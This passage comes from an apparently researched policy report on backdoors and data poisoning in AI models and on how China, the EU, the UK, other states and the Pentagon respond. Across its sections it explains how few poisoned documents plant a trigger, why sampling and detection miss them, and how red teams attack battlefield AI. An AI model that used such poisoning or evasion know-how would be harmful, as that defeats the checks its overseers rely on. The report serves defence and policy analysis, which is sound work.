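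The ministry's warning was prompted by Chinese media reports about businesses that flood the web with invented reviews and product comparisons so that chatbots will recommend their clients. The ministry wrote that hostile foreign forces may use the same channels to spread political rumours, but it gave no example of this and named no backdoored model. Its argument is based on what an attacker could do, as is much of Hershkovitz's Israeli primer from the same month.

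The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then added data poisoning to a four-month enforcement campaign against AI abuses (MLex, *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks*, 2026). The first practical effect was therefore on activity inside China.

### Approval before launch

Since August 2023, China has required security reviews and registration for AI services aimed at the public. According to Help Net Security, the regulator has not approved any leading American model, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot lawfully offer their products to the public there. The regulator can keep a model out without claiming that anything is wrong with it. Both companies also leave mainland China out of the regions they officially serve.

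Poisoning is a small part of what the reviews look for. A technical document issued in 2024 by China's cyber security standards committee to guide the reviews told developers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand. At least 96% had to be free of forbidden content, so a sample of 4,000 could pass with 160 bad items. A sample that size would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest models. The check works for common, easily recognised content, such as political material that Beijing forbids, but is nearly useless against a few documents written to plant a trigger.

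Many Chinese programmers use American models anyway, through "relay services" that pass their requests abroad. China's security ministry warned about these services in June 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). It said that some kept users' data without proper encryption, so the data could be leaked or sold, and it also raised concerns about unauthorised transfers of data abroad. The ministry was warning about the relay companies and did not allege that the American models themselves had hidden behaviour.

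### Nvidia's chips

Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and to hand over supporting documents. Nvidia is the American company whose chips train and run most leading AI models. The alleged backdoor was a way to track the chips or switch them off remotely. That would be a function of the hardware, and the regulator did not suggest that it would change what a model had learned.

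The regulator gave two grounds for summoning Nvidia in a statement quoted by TRT World (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in advanced chips sold abroad, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. The regulator published no test of an H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, so this one was not a finding of guilt.

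Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also opposed proposals to make such controls compulsory. A manufacturer would say this whether or not it was true. But the American lawmakers' demand for a law, the regulator's first ground, doesn't count against the denial, because they would have had less reason to demand one if the chips already reported their location to Washington.

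The demand shows that some American politicians want the power Beijing fears, and a future law could require Nvidia to provide it. American officials reason the same way when they say Beijing could order DeepSeek to tamper with a model. In both cases, the evidence concerns the other government's power over a company, and none of it comes from the product itself.

Beijing has other reasons to avoid Nvidia's chips, including that it wants to build up Chinese chipmakers. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, but the company has since sold only small amounts there and the Chinese government has been slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). That reluctance is not evidence that Chinese engineers had found a backdoor.

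### The hidden check in Claude Code

China's complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is much better supported. A Reddit user found that versions released since 2 April 2026 had been secretly checking for signs of a connection to China. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, when someone connected through a proxy (an intermediate server), the program checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi and whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese domain or AI laboratory. It then reported the result by changing the date format and the shape of an apostrophe in the text it sent to Anthropic with each request. Users could not see these changes, which were not in the release notes, and the code was scrambled to make it harder to find.

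Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, publicly confirmed the check. He said it was an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and that Anthropic was removing it. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of distilling its models, banned its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July.

On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which belongs to the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* reports that the database listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and said they might send a user's region and identity identifiers to remote servers without consent. The database advised users to remove those versions or upgrade to a clean one, and to monitor the network traffic of programming tools. It called the threat "severe",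 according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

Like a backdoor in a model, the check was hidden and depended on particular conditions, and Anthropic added it deliberately. But it was in the program on the user's computer, not in Claude's weights, which is why a user could find it by examining the code and an update could remove it. The Reddit user also showed less than the official warning suggests. The signal revealed whether someone seemed to be in China or connected to a Chinese laboratory, and nobody has shown that it carried files or passwords. The Reddit user worried more that a company willing to hide this check could hide something worse, because the tool can read a user's files and run commands.

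Even so, the Claude Code case is stronger evidence of deliberate concealment than anyone has published about a Chinese model. DeepSeek's privacy policy disclosed that it stores data in China, and the Qwen model that tried to contact a server in Beijing may have learned to do so in training. Anthropic admitted what it had done and why. Its motive was to protect its business, and Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code* points out that China had not approved its services anyway. But Chinese officials can now cite a real example of American software secretly treating Chinese users differently.

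Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that two months later Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber when he listed the main risks of AI. He was concerned about how quickly the models could help people find and exploit software flaws. The House committees in Washington also drew their examples of actual harm from how people use capable models. Chen did not allege that the American models had hidden behaviour, or that anyone had used either of them against China.

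### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names both data poisoning and model poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or on the pre-trained components a developer builds on. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety of electricity supplies. The ministry's bid-rating model would probably not count as high-risk, although a backdoor in it could be expensive.

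The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the European market under its own name, wherever it is based. If a German company builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded Chinese model, it has to deal with the risk that someone poisoned the model before the download. The Act doesn't specify how, and research on detection suggests that the company can't be sure of succeeding.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Open-weight models in this group are not exempt, so the duties apply to Chinese developers that release them in Europe.

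| Who must comply | Duty relevant to poisoning | Start date in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Adversarial testing and adequate cyber security | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Providers of most high-risk systems | Measures against data and model poisoning | August 2026 |
| Providers of high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | The same | August 2027 |

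The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. In November 2025, it proposed delaying the dates for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 15 requires resistance to "unauthorised third parties", so it covers an outsider who poisons a developer's data but not a developer that plants a backdoor in its own model. Article 55's duty to protect a model from attack has the same limit. A dishonest developer might still break the Act's rules on documentation or testing, but a regulator would first have to discover the backdoor. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a backdoor could do the most damage, and leaves those uses to each member state.

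Another EU proposal addresses suppliers that a government distrusts. In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act so that it could identify countries that pose serious non-technical risks to technology supply chains, such as interference by their governments. Companies under those countries' control could then lose the right to supply important components in 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and health. As with the American orders, nobody would have to find a backdoor first. The immediate target is telecoms equipment, where the EU has relied since 2020 on voluntary measures that member states applied unevenly. But the proposal also covers software. If it became law, the Commission could apply the restrictions to an AI model by deciding that the model was a key component of, for example, a hospital's systems.

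### The UK's code of practice

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, treats poisoning as a problem of secure design. In November 2023 it and CISA published guidelines for developing AI securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice, written with the NCSC's help, with 13 principles for companies that develop and run AI systems. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that April.

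The code asks developers to consider data poisoning when they assess threats, to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release, and to record where they obtained public training data. It asks for these records because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The records can't prevent poisoning, but they would help investigators afterwards. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice, for instance because no other supplier could do the job. The code doesn't require organisations to avoid models from any particular country.

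When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, said people would have to make their own choices about it for the time being. But the UK has been willing to exclude a Chinese supplier before, as it did with Huawei.

From 2010 a special centre in Oxfordshire inspected Huawei's equipment and code for British networks. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws and said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment, but the NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused the flaws. The government still let Huawei supply part of the new 5G network. It reversed that decision in July 2020, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and ordered the equipment removed by the end of 2027. Inspectors had not found a backdoor, but the NCSC had concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the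 risk if Huawei had to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek elsewhere

On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies not to use DeepSeek because the service sends data across borders and might leak it. The cabinet confirmed the ban a few days later and objected to political censorship in the model's answers. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned the public about five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, saying they collected too much data, repeated Beijing's positions and could write code for cyber attacks.

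South Korea's privacy regulator stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025. It later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies abroad without proper consent. One recipient was an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The app returned in late April after DeepSeek changed its practices. Several ministries had also blocked it on their own computers.

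Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products on 4 February 2025. The Department of Home Affairs cited how much data DeepSeek collects and the possibility that a foreign government could demand it in ways that conflict with Australian law. The order refers to a threat and risk analysis that the department has not published.

On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. It had asked what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, a response the authority called completely insufficient. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because the company had not shown that data sent to China had the protection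 European law requires.

Czechia barred DeepSeek from public administration in July 2025. Its cyber security agency, NÚKIB, cited weak data protection, the collection of details that could identify users, and the Chinese laws DeepSeek must obey. The agency exempted DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them on its own machines without contact with the company's servers.

| Government or authority | Data transfer or access from China | Privacy and data collection | Propaganda or censorship | Hidden behaviour in the model |
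|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, in the later warning | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Italy | Raised as a question | Yes | No | No |
| Berlin, Germany | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Czechia | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Officials did not give a backdoor in the model as their reason in any of the six cases. This may reflect what governments could prove more than what worried them. Data transfers were easy to establish because DeepSeek's privacy policy disclosed them. Three of the authorities enforce privacy law and had no power to act against a suspected backdoor. Intelligence agencies may have had other, undisclosed concerns, and Australia's unpublished analysis could contain some. The Czech exception is better evidence of what officials were thinking, because it allows a use that would prevent a data leak but would not remove a backdoor.

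### Engineering rules or exclusion

Governments have mostly chosen engineering rules when they regulate a whole market, including their own companies. The EU can't ban every developer whose model might contain a backdoor, because no developer can prove that its model doesn't. Banning a supplier is easier and takes little evidence when a government is deciding what its own officials may use, the supplier answers to a rival state, and another product will do the job. Some bans don't depend on the supplier's ties to a rival state. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers to protect confidential documents.

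Governments often combine restrictions on foreign AI with security measures that apply whatever the origin. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal systems in February 2025, and in May it co-signed guidance on AI data security, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, that covers data from anywhere. China tells its own developers to clean their data and uses its approval system to keep foreign services out. Its remedy for users of Claude Code was an upgrade, because someone had found the code in question and Anthropic had removed it. An upgrade is an option only when investigators know what the hidden behaviour is.

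The British experience with Huawei suggests how a government might move from engineering rules to exclusion without catching a supplier in sabotage. Britain accepted the risk while it thought inspection gave it some control, and stopped when it lost that confidence. Inspection of AI models is already weaker than inspection of Huawei's code was, so a government that applied the same reasoning would now keep models from distrusted countries out of its most sensitive systems. Most governments haven't gone that far with models whose weights they can run themselves, probably because they have focused on data. If a country with an exception like Czechia's took hidden triggers seriously, it would narrow that exception, at least for work in which officials can't check the model's answers.

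## Protecting a country's own models and weapons

Excluding foreign suppliers does not prevent backdoors in models built at home. An insider at an American developer could plant one, or an outsider could get poisoned text into the training data, and the armed forces might install the model because they trust its maker. They already rely on commercial models for serious work. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that American forces used Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for analysing battlefield data, in an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, and that its operators questioned it through Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk two months earlier.

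### Why weapons are harder to protect

On a battlefield, the enemy controls much of a model's input, including what enemy soldiers wear and how their vehicles are painted, so it can present a trigger without breaking into any computer system. In IARPA's example, a military patch makes a model classify a soldier as a civilian. If the enemy kept the patch in storage until war broke out, testers couldn't collect photographs of it beforehand.

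Testers also have few chances to try a weapon under realistic conditions. *SABER*, a page from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says that researchers have mostly tried poisoning and other attacks in simulations or tightly controlled settings. Nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Some attacks may work less well on a battlefield, because dust or a bad camera angle can hide a trigger, but defences that did well in a laboratory may fail there too.

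A weapon's error can kill people, and AI leaves operators less time to notice one. An officer told CBS News that one targeting decision in Morocco took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined signals intelligence with public data. Its false conclusion almost led to a confrontation with China, though tampering may not have been involved.

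Armed forces also change their models after putting them into service. Army Cyber Command has used AI agents on its networks since April 2026 and retrains them when their work falls short, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). People check the agents' work daily. Each retraining is another chance for poisoned data to enter the model, and earlier test results no longer describe the model in use.

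### SABER

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is DARPA's main response to the shortage of realistic tests. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data.

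The plan begins with four months of preparation. The red team then spends nine months attacking ground vehicles in four exercises, repeats the process with drones, and writes up the tactics that worked. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says each exercise will last at least a week. The red team will have different amounts of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. If an attack works only with full access, the armed forces can concentrate on protecting the weights and training data. If it works with almost none, they may have to change the vehicle.

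SABER should produce some evidence about backdoors, because DARPA intends to test poisoned data pipelines. But DARPA does not guarantee that the defending team will retrain its model on the poisoned data, so some of the attacks may never reach a model. TrojAI's researchers examined finished models for hidden triggers, whereas SABER's red team succeeds if it degrades the vehicle's performance and its human supervisor's decisions, which it may do without a backdoor.

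SABER's biggest gap is that it leaves out large language models, which companies are already putting into weapons, and covers small models that classify or detect things. *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* (Jacobs) describes a demonstration by the start-up Scout AI in which a model with more than 100 billion weights planned an attack and delegated the work to models of about 10 billion weights on a vehicle and its drones. One drone blew up an empty truck without anyone intervening. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports using such models but says it is hard to verify that they behave reliably and securely.

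SABER's researchers look for weaknesses but don't develop defences themselves. They will share what they learn with the defending team. The exercises require a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so a civilian agency with a similar problem may never see the results.

The work has also started late. BAE Systems' two-year contract, worth up to $3.9 million, began on 1 February 2026, according to the federal contract tracker HigherGov (2026). BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin the same month, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May. If the preparation stage began with BAE's contract, the attacks on ground vehicles should last until early 2027 and those on drones until late 2027.

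DARPA said on 14 January 2026 that driving software from RACER, another of its programmes, was ready to go to military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). A question in the SABER FAQ is based on the assumption that RACER is one of the red team's targets, and DARPA doesn't correct this in its answer. Units could therefore receive the software before the red team has finished attacking it. SIGNAL Media reports that the Pentagon finds AI systems hard to test once they are in the field, which is a good reason to finish the red team's work before units receive the software.

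### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies the software-component approach to military AI. It warns of poisoned datasets and compromised commercial products, and says that poorly assessed training data may introduce a backdoor. Its remedies include records of where data came from, integrity checks, bills of materials and restricted access. The scans it describes look for known vulnerabilities listed in catalogues, which don't cover backdoors in a model's weights. But the guide also says that testers need to try AI under realistic conditions against an active opponent.

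Most of the guide is advice, and each part of the department chooses which measures suit its systems. The guide doesn't apply to systems already in operation, although their owners should use it when updating them. If a team can't fix a serious flaw, the responsible official may still approve the system after documenting the risk.

The Pentagon has since made the guide compulsory for some AI coding tools. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, from 8 September 2026, teams writing proprietary software may use only AI services that meet the guide's security requirements and have formal approval. They must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any change to functions that affect security or safety. Reviewers may still miss a subtle flaw that a backdoored coding agent inserted. Teams must also record which models and versions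 they used, which would help them find the suspect code if someone discovered the backdoor.

Congress set further duties in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026. The dates below come from Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 of that act (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA*, 2025).

| Section | What the department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a security policy for all its AI | 16 June 2026 |
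| 1512 | Report to Congress on its AI security, including the risks of foreign models | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write a security framework for the AI it buys, and bind contractors to it | None, but a status update was due on 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Create a team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish a standard method of assessment | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess every major AI system | 1 January 2028 |

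It is unclear whether the department met the 2026 deadlines. In August, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the section 1512 report as still to come.

Section 1513 could do the most about backdoors, because it covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats in the department's own workforce. Its definition of the AI to be protected is broad, and includes weights, training data and the software that evaluates a model. The strictest rules must give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems. But Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of the rules against how much they would slow AI down.

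The lack of a deadline is a serious weakness. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, the contractor certification scheme on which Congress wanted to base the framework began with a law for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finalise. The Pentagon has since suspended the scheme's next phase.

Section 1533 sets a schedule but may miss some weapons, because it defines a major AI system as one that, among other things, has at least 500 users in the department each year. That would exclude a targeting model on a specialised weapon with 50 trained operators, though a logistics planning model would easily qualify. The required assessment covers performance, documentation, testing and security but does not mention backdoors or poisoning, so the team that writes the assessment method will decide how much attention they get. Lawfare notes that section 6603 of the same act requires testing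 standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, with more testing where the risk is greater.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies, the agencies must guarantee that no supplier or adversary can disable, degrade or modify a system in service without federal knowledge and approval. That would address someone editing a model's weights after delivery, but not a backdoor already present when the model arrives. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for a joint strategy on AI assurance, a roadmap that includes an AI test range, and partnerships with companies to secure advanced models.

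In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract terms. The department has already done this with another policy. In October 2026 it issued standard terms requiring "unbiased AI", about ten months after the White House budget office told agencies to adopt them. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, contractors have 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output, and officials may ask how the contractors trained and evaluated the model. The same questions would help in a search for poisoned data.

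### Red teams and certification

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to run mock attacks on American AI developers before a foreign state attacks them. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a company's training systems, while private specialists in machine-learning security would start with some access and try to poison a model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest separate exercises because few teams can do both well. They cite a 1997 exercise in which NSA hackers used publicly available tools to show how poorly military networks and critical infrastructure were defended. That exercise eventually led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

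One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could be compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The attackers would begin with full access and lose some of it each round, which would show how much protection a company needs. They would work on replicas, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure replicas are realistic enough.

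These exercises would be good at exposing stolen passwords, careless access rules and engineers who can change training data without a second person's approval. They would not find a backdoor already planted in a model. Banerjee and Aarne also say they don't know how to test poisoning of the web text used in pretraining, since later training might remove the backdoor. This is a large gap, because poisoning web text requires no break-in. A government laboratory could narrow it by putting small models through every stage of training, including safety training, and checking which backdoors survive.

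In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) proposes similar exercises led by the NSA and CISA. They would include physical intrusion into data centres, but participation would be voluntary for companies.

The government has started examining commercial models, though apparently not for backdoors. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary clearinghouse through which the Pentagon can scan companies' AI systems for software vulnerabilities before release, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that developers of models with potential as cyber weapons could give the government 30 days to examine them, and that the leading companies had agreed. He talked about finding weaknesses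 in power grids and hospitals that such a model could exploit, and did not mention looking for anything hidden in the model itself.

The TrojAI programme's final report recommended that dedicated teams or a certification body test models before any critical use. Such a body could develop skills and collect test models that no single agency would have. It would catch crude triggers like those TrojAI's detectors found, but it couldn't certify that a model has no backdoor. Each certificate would also apply to only one version of a model. If certification took 30 days and a unit retrained its model every week, the certified version would be at least four versions out of date when the certificate arrived. Certification is therefore more practical for a drone's vision model, which might stay the same for a year, than for the Army's cyber agents.

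A compulsory scheme would also face political resistance. The June order rejected a licensing system for AI development, as the Washington Examiner noted, and the Pentagon suspended its contractor certification scheme partly to reduce the burden on companies. Section 1533's assessments come closest to what TrojAI's researchers wanted, but the department would be assessing its own systems.

### Security standards and the speed of adoption

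Banerjee and Aarne's second recommendation is a set of voluntary NIST standards for developers of the most advanced models, with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against insiders and criminal groups with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million. The middle level would defend against attacks by many foreign intelligence agencies, each using around 100 people and $10 million over a year. The highest would defend against a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years and close to $1 billion.

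The standards would cover data provenance, access to weights, monitoring for insider threats, and checks that the model in use matches the approved one. They would make tampering harder at every stage and leave better records if it happened anyway. NIST could write the lowest level first, even though Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They accept that the highest level has to wait for technology that doesn't yet exist.

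Mahmood wants the Pentagon to go beyond voluntary standards and make protection against poisoning a condition of its AI contracts. He also suggests that Congress could impose minimum standards on all large developers within months. He notes that Section 1513 applies only to companies that supply the Pentagon, and that these no longer include every leading developer.

Mahmood mainly argues that security would speed up the adoption of AI. In his view, officials hesitate to use agents because they can't tell whether the agents are safe, and a clear standard would let them approve their use. CAISI has said that security concerns are holding back the use of agents in government. He adds that the Labor Department's chief AI officer wants stronger safeguards for agents than for other AI tools.

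The Pentagon's experience gives this argument only limited support. Michael said in June 2026 that monthly AI users in government had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, so weak standards were not stopping ordinary use. Many of those people may only be asking a chatbot to draft an email, whereas Mahmood is concerned with agents that can run code and delete files. But Army Cyber Command has also been expanding its use of agents. The argument is more convincing for cautious civilian agencies than for armed forces under orders to move quickly.

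A standard could also encourage adoption without making a model much safer. An official who sees that a developer complies may stop asking about backdoors, even though the developer could still have trained on 250 poisoned documents. The standard should therefore list the attacks it covers.

Developers would pay for most of this, and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind rivals that didn't. Mahmood sees this as a reason for the government to coordinate the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes section 1513 in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, but others are wary of anything that slows the armed forces down. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in October 2026 that the armed forces should not shy away from AI "because of potential fears".

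Screening staff could be the most expensive safeguard. Mahmood reports that more than 40% of top AI researchers at American companies and institutions earned their first degree in China, and argues that Chinese law leaves them little choice but to help Beijing's intelligence services. Where someone studied is very weak evidence of their loyalty, and a company that excluded people on that basis would lose many of its best researchers. Requiring two people to approve any change to the training data would cost less and would also guard against American insiders.

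### Sharing warnings and paying for research

An attacker who poisons public web pages may affect several developers at once, but each developer sees only its own data. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to run a centre through which a developer that finds poisoned pages could warn the others. Intelligence agencies would share what they know about attackers, and companies would report attempted attacks. The centre would be fairly cheap and could catch a campaign that no company recognised alone, but it would do little about an insider at a single company.

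President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a similar centre in July 2025, but for critical infrastructure operators that use AI, not for the companies that develop it. Those companies have already agreed to share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Banerjee and Aarne say this arrangement lacks government participation and legal protection. Competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, and the existing exemptions for cyber security may not cover data poisoning. Mahmood says regulators made matters worse in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and wants new ones that expressly permit cooperation on security.

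Finally, Banerjee and Aarne recommend three research programmes at agencies such as DARPA and IARPA. The first would build on TrojAI, with one team hiding backdoors and another searching for them. The second would work on protecting the computers used for training, and the third on getting useful work from a model that nobody fully trusts. To attract good managers, the agencies could open an office near San Francisco and let researchers work one or two days a week. Mahmood suggests spending tens of millions of dollars a year on related research and offering prizes for breakthroughs. The three SABER contracts mentioned above total about $12.6 million over two years.

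Research on detection would not catch any backdoors at first, and the mathematical limits on detection mean it will never catch all of them. It is still the proposal with the fewest opponents, and the other proposals depend on it because red teams and certifiers need better detectors for large language models than TrojAI produced. Operators can also monitor a deployed model and limit what it can do, which would help against a backdoor that every earlier check missed.

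The government has taken steps towards most of these proposals, but none of the steps below matches its proposal in full.

| Proposal | Closest official step by December 2026 | What that step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercises at AI developers | SABER; the voluntary 30-day examinations | SABER excludes language models; the examinations seem to concern hacking ability |
| Security standards for developers | Section 1513; the security guidance that NSPM-11 calls for | Section 1513 has no deadline and covers only the Pentagon's suppliers |
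| Centre for sharing threat information | The AI Action Plan's proposal; the clearinghouse set up in June | The plan covers users of AI; the clearinghouse deals with software vulnerabilities |
| New research programmes | SABER | Detection in large models, and defences |
| Certification before critical use | Section 1533 assessments, due by 2028 | Independence from the department, and possibly small weapon systems |

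The House Armed Services Committee's proposed programme for reporting AI incidents in the defence department would add to this if it became law.

### Trusting the inspectors

Anyone with enough access to check a private company's model thoroughly may also be able to tamper with it or steal it. The NSA, which would lead the exercises Mahmood proposes, protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones. A team that learned how to get a backdoor past a developer's defences could use the method in a real attack on that developer's customers abroad or on another company. Foreign governments would then have the same reason to distrust American models that Washington gives for distrusting Chinese ones.

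Replicas reduce the danger because the red team never touches the weights that customers use. The company can also compare hashes of the real weights before and after an exercise. Neither precaution stops the team from remembering what it learned. Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified so that enemies can't use them as a guide, and anonymized lessons shared with other companies. This secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to find out whether an agency had kept a useful weakness to itself.

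Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet about backdoors. A developer that found one that was hard to remove might have to restart its training run, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be financially catastrophic. If it told the government, it could also lose customers, and the Pentagon might designate it a supply-chain risk, since the law allows this even when the supplier is the victim. Mahmood cites reports that security staff at AI companies feel discouraged from telling policymakers about serious problems, and wants Congress to protect staff who do.

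Whistleblower protection helps only if an employee knows about the compromise and is willing to speak. An antitrust exemption would let a company warn its competitors, but it wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using the warning as grounds for exclusion. Congress could promise that a prompt report would not by itself lead to a designation. The Pentagon would still need to stop using the model immediately, so a developer that reported a backdoor could still lose its contract.
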